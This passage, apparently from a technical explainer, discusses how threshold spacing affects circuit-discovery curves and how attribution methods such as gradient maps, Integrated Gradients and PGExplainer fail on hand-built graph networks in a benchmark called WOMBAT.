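| A | 0.954 | 0.993 |
| B | 0.959 | 0.918 |

With ten levels, B seems slightly better. The first level includes 100 connections, five times the size of the circuit, and at that level B has found all 20 of the circuit's connections while A has found 19. The coarse curve therefore doesn't show the 80 mistakes at the top of B's ranking. When every distinct score is used as a threshold, A scores higher. If each threshold requires a new run, as with ACDC, the thresholds should at least be closely spaced around the expected size of the circuit.

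### From built networks to trained ones

Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models only if it reaches a set standard on every model in the class. One failure on a built network in the class is therefore enough to refute a claim of faithfulness, but successes on selected networks can't establish it, however many there are. Many methods are claimed to work for any network of a certain type, so this is a fair test of that claim.

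*WOMBAT* does not establish how often the failures occur in trained networks, and it warns against using it as a ranking of methods. The 14 motifs contain no rings, which excludes much of chemistry, and the researchers picked them for their range of sizes rather than at random. The networks also have features that training may not produce, such as sharp on-off checks and final layers full of zeros. PGExplainer's poor results depend directly on those zeros.

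The researchers also tried a more conventional design. They set the weights of a standard type of graph layer by hand to detect molecules with both a bound fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond, and the model made no errors on a million molecules. The mean areas under the curve were far lower than before, at 0.79 for gradient maps, 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, 0.65 for Shapley value sampling and 0.50 for PGExplainer. Only gradient maps achieved any perfect scores, on three of 9,999 molecules.

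The reason is that this network encodes oxygen as a list of zeros, which leaves Integrated Gradients nothing to credit, even though the network's output depends on the oxygen being present. The same goes for the atom bonded to the fluorine, which matters only because it is present. Integrated Gradients consistently credited the fluorine and the carbon but not these two atoms. If all the other atoms score zero, such a map has an area under the curve of 0.75. The method described the numerical inputs correctly but missed the effect of an atom's presence. The same could be expected in trained graph networks, where the presence of a bond also matters.

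So the scores on the 14 main networks, high or low, can't be used to predict scores on other designs. The mechanism of each failure carries over best, because a researcher can look for it in a trained network. If the gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, a gradient map will provide little information about those predictions. For Integrated Gradients, a researcher can plot each part's gradient against $\alpha$. If a part's score comes almost entirely from a narrow spike, and removing the part leaves the output unchanged, the part may appear in the map because of the path rather than the input.
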